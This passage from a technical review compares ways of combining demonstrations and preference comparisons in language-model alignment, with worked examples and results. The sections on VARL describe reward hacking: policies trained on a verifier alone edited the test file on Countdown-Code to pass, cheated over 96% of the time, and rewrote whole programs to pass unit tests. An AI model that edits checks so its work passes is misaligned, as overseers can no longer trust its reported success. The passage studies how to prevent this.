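C appears only in the demonstrations, so the policy writes it 10% of the time at any positive weight. The weight affects only the split between A and B, which appear in both datasets. At equal weight, A has the higher reward, so best-of-N would choose it, but the policy writes B more often because the reference policy already favours B.

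The form of the comparison term also matters. Li and colleagues first derive it from the same choice model as the demonstrations, so that a response the reference policy writes more often is more likely to win. Under this model, B would be expected to win 60% of comparisons even if its reward equalled A's, and the joint lead for A would rise to 0.30. The Bradley–Terry form, which their algorithm uses, is more sensible because a labeller who reads both responses has no reason to favour the one a language model produces more often.

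### What a disagreement means

The joint fit produces an estimate even when no single reward explains both datasets. In the example, A's fitted lead of +0.09 matches neither the demonstrator's strong preference for A relative to the reference policy nor the labellers' preference for B.

A developer can test whether the disagreement is more than chance by fitting the two datasets separately and together. The separate fits have a combined log-likelihood 2.1 nats higher than the joint fit. By the standard likelihood-ratio test, a gap at least that large would arise about 4% of the time if the same reward had produced both datasets, though the test is only approximate with so few observations. Neither dataset is strong evidence by itself. For example, B would win seven or more of ten comparisons 17% of the time if the two responses were equally good.

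If the disagreement is real, the demonstrator and the labellers may have followed different instructions, as when InstructGPT's developers changed their priorities between collecting training data and evaluating the model. The demonstrator may also have a habit that readers dislike, or the objective may have started from the wrong default. The objective treats the demonstrations as evidence that the demonstrator favours A because the reference policy seldom writes A. But suppose the demonstrator, without considering quality, would write A 14 times for every three times they write B. Writing A only twice as often as B then implies a preference for B, with the same 0.85 lead that the comparisons gave.

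These explanations need different fixes. New instructions make one dataset obsolete, a bad habit is a reason to trust the comparisons, and a wrong default is a reason to change the reference policy in the demonstration term. Adjusting $w$ does not show which explanation applies, so it is better to look at the prompts where the two separate fits disagree most before choosing a weight.

### Averaging the signals or adding them

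The standard sequence also combines both signals, since SFT uses the demonstrations and reward modelling uses the comparisons. Li and colleagues show that, when every response can have its own score, the resulting policy is optimal for the sum of two rewards, one implied by each dataset. The joint policy is instead a weighted average of the policies that the two datasets would produce separately, and each policy's weight grows with the size of its dataset.

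In the example, SFT takes the policy to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a preference reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 then lowers A relative to B by 0.85. Measured from the original reference policy, A's lead after both steps is 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the joint fit. With 1,000 demonstrations in the same proportions and the same ten comparisons, the two-step lead is still 0.25, while the joint lead rises to 1.08. Li and colleagues therefore expect joint training to help most when one dataset is much larger than the other, and the conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), reports its largest gains in that setting.

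The argument leaves out the KL weight, which developers already tune. They can raise it when comparisons are scarce to reduce the effect of an unreliable reward model. Counting data is also a doubtful way to set weights, since 1,000 demonstrations that share one author's bad habit shouldn't outweigh ten careful comparisons.

When the signals agree, adding them lets the standard sequence go beyond the demonstrator. If A had won seven of the ten comparisons, the sum would give it a lead of 1.95, while the joint fit would give it 0.97. The joint fit stays close to what each dataset implies, so a developer who wants to surpass the demonstrator with a joint reward has to optimise the finished reward further, at a lower KL weight.

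Some versions drop the reward model and train the policy directly, as DPO does, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of $r$. The joint objective is then the SFT loss plus the DPO loss, and the method is called regularized preference optimization. In the three-response example, it reaches the same probabilities, (0.38, 0.52, 0.10). With real networks, the two approaches would give different results, because an explicit reward model can score new responses while the policy trains.

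### Results of joint training

The language-model experiments support joint training, but less strongly than the robot experiments. Li and colleagues trained Pythia policies of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They used 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations and the rest of the data as comparisons. AIHF eventually scored higher than standard RLHF on the Beaver reward model at every policy size, and its 1-billion-parameter policy stayed closer to the starting policy than RLHF's did. Because every demonstration was already the preferred response in a comparison, the experiment doesn't show what an independent set of demonstrations would add.

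A similar concern applies to a test on film reviews, because the sentiment classifier that served as the true reward had also effectively chosen the demonstrations. The task was to continue a review with positive sentiment. Li and colleagues trained a policy against the classifier, used the policy's highest-scoring outputs as demonstrations, and built comparisons from the rest. With 3,000 demonstrations and between 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons, AIHF reached a higher true reward than the preference-only methods at almost every KL divergence, which suggests that the demonstrations delayed over-optimisation.

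For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the data were 208,000 UltraChat dialogues and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Zeng and colleagues report RewardBench scores for three reward models that used these comparisons. The last row is the first round of their group's demonstration-only reward, which started from the same Mistral checkpoint:

| Reward learned from | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
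|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, implicit DPO reward | 37.5% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| Demonstrations only | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% |

The joint reward scored 1.5 points higher on average than the Bradley–Terry model, and all of that gain came from Reasoning. It kept nearly all of the comparisons' advantage on Chat and Safety and gained part of the demonstrations' advantage on Reasoning. A developer would hope for this pattern, but the overall gain is small and the table gives no error bars. The team fitted this reward with negatives from the starting model, so the result is evidence for pooling the data but not for alternating reward and policy updates.

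In the table, the demonstration-only reward trails the best preference-trained models by about 20 points, but a Bradley–Terry model trained from the same checkpoint beats it by less than 3 points. Most of the 20-point gap must therefore come from better data, larger networks and better training recipes.

Li and colleagues report that the policy trained with AIHF beat every baseline on the Open LLM Leaderboard, including Zephyr, which they use as the RLHF model. Zephyr's developers trained it with DPO, so this result doesn't compare AIHF with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from preferences.

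### One after the other, and with uncertainty

Researchers combined the two signals before language models used either. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents first to imitate demonstrations and then to maximise a reward learned from comparisons of short clips. According to Li and colleagues, adding demonstrations usually gave much better results than either signal alone. Starting with imitation makes sense because a randomly initialised agent rarely does anything worth comparing. SFT comes before preference learning in language models for the same reason.

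Robotics research from 2019 to 2022 used Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best one. Demonstrations and comparisons each update the distribution, and the robot can ask a person about the comparison that would reduce its uncertainty most. The reward had to be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Li and colleagues also consider the extra questions too burdensome for many uses.

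A Bayesian treatment would show how uncertain the estimate in the worked example is. With a flat prior, the most probable lead for A is still +0.09, but the posterior standard deviation is about 0.46. A therefore has only about a 57% chance of having the higher reward, and a developer would do better to collect more comparisons than to train a policy on the difference.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models using a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to one that is too complicated to compute. They object that Bradley–Terry training learns only the difference between two responses, and only at the end of the text, so they model a reward for each response separately and for intermediate steps within it. They report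 better results than existing methods in reward modelling, reinforcement learning and direct policy training. Their demonstrations are the winning and losing responses in preference data, so the method extracts more from comparisons but doesn't add an independent source of expert text.

### Demonstrations as a target score

Demonstrations can also limit how far a policy exploits a reward model that someone has already trained on comparisons. Rita and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Countering Reward Over-Optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy tries to match the score of the demonstration for the same prompt, and doesn't try to maximise the score:

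$$R(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{demo}})\big)^2.$$

The reward model discussed earlier scored a 532-token response at 0.39 and a 1,480-token response at 5.95. A policy that maximises this reward writes longer and longer text. If the 532-token response is the demonstration, the new objective gives it 0 and the longer response about −31, which removes the incentive to write at length without changing the reward model.

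The target also limits improvement. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 1.10, 0 and −1.61, and B is the demonstration for the prompt. The policy then receives a reward of 0 for B and −1.21 for A, although the reward model scores A higher. A response can also reach the target score while having little in common with the demonstration. The method suits a developer who trusts the demonstrations more than the reward model's high scores.

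### Multiplying by a verifier's reward

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies a verifier's reward of 1 or 0 by the probability $D$ from a discriminator that they retrain alongside the policy. A response that fails verification gets no reward, however closely it resembles the demonstrations. Among responses that pass, those with a higher $D$ get more reward.

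They tested three tasks:

| Task | Policy | Verifier used in training | Accuracy or win rate before VARL | After VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Python bugs | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Unit tests | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | Llama, 8 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite prefers the story to a human one | 2% | 22% |
| Countdown-Code | Qwen, 3 billion | A test file that the policy can edit | 20% | 60% |

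Training on the verifier alone did about as well on bug fixing and slightly better on stories, but it changed how the policy wrote. The bug fixes passed their tests by rewriting whole programs, even though the prompt asked for corrections only. More than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. VARL's edits were about as small as human programmers' edits, and its stories were more varied and closer to human ones in genre, pacing and similar features. (GPT-5.5 judged the win rates in the table, so the policy didn't train against its final judge.)

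Countdown-Code is designed to elicit cheating. The policy returns a solution and a copy of the test file, so it can pass by changing the tests. Starting from SFT, policies trained with only the verifier's reward cheated more than 96% of the time at each of the three KL weights tried. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of model output. They think the KL penalty fails because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the SFT model's usual text.

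The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them also cheated, which makes the result harder to explain. If only about 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer at about $0.1/(0.1+0.01)=0.91$ and an honest one at about $0.9/(0.9+0.99)=0.48$. The reward should then push the policy back towards cheating, at least until it cheats as often as the demonstrations. Perhaps the policy's cheating looked different from o4-mini's, or the policy had stopped producing cheating answers for reinforcement learning to reward. In either case, the low rate may depend on details of training that another developer wouldn't reproduce. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent such exploits.

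The discriminator's input mattered most for stories. When the discriminator received the full text, it relied on length, which made the policy's stories swing between long and short. The verifier's reward also stayed lower than when the discriminator received summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote these summaries and served as the training judge, so a fault it overlooks might affect neither signal.

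### Adding rewards or gating one with the other

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards. On bug fixing this made little difference, because small edits both resemble human fixes and can pass the tests. On Countdown-Code, it encouraged cheating. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems honestly, and the discriminator gives a correct honest answer 0.6, a wrong honest answer 0.7 and a cheating answer 0.05. The average rewards are:

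| Behaviour | Sum of the rewards | Product of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.2(1.6) + 0.8(0.7) = 0.88 | 0.2(0.6) = 0.12 |
| Cheating | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the verifier's and discriminator's scores rewards cheating, because the certain point from the verifier outweighs the discriminator's low score. Multiplying them removes most of that benefit, because the discriminator's score is low. A sum also needs a weight to set how much resemblance to the demonstrations equals one passed test, but a product does not.

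Multiplying the two signals only works if both have a meaningful zero, and a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't. Suppose response A has a preference score of 2 and $D=0.4$, and response B has a preference score of 1 and $D=0.7$. The products are 0.8 and 0.7, so A ranks higher. Adding 1 to both preference scores leaves the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities unchanged, but the products become 1.2 and 1.4, so B ranks higher.

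A developer with only preference data can avoid this by converting the score into the probability of beating a fixed opponent, such as the demonstration for the same prompt. This probability lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The verifier in the story experiment works similarly, giving a story credit when a judge prefers it to the human one. Damani and colleagues did not try the product with a reward model trained on human comparisons.
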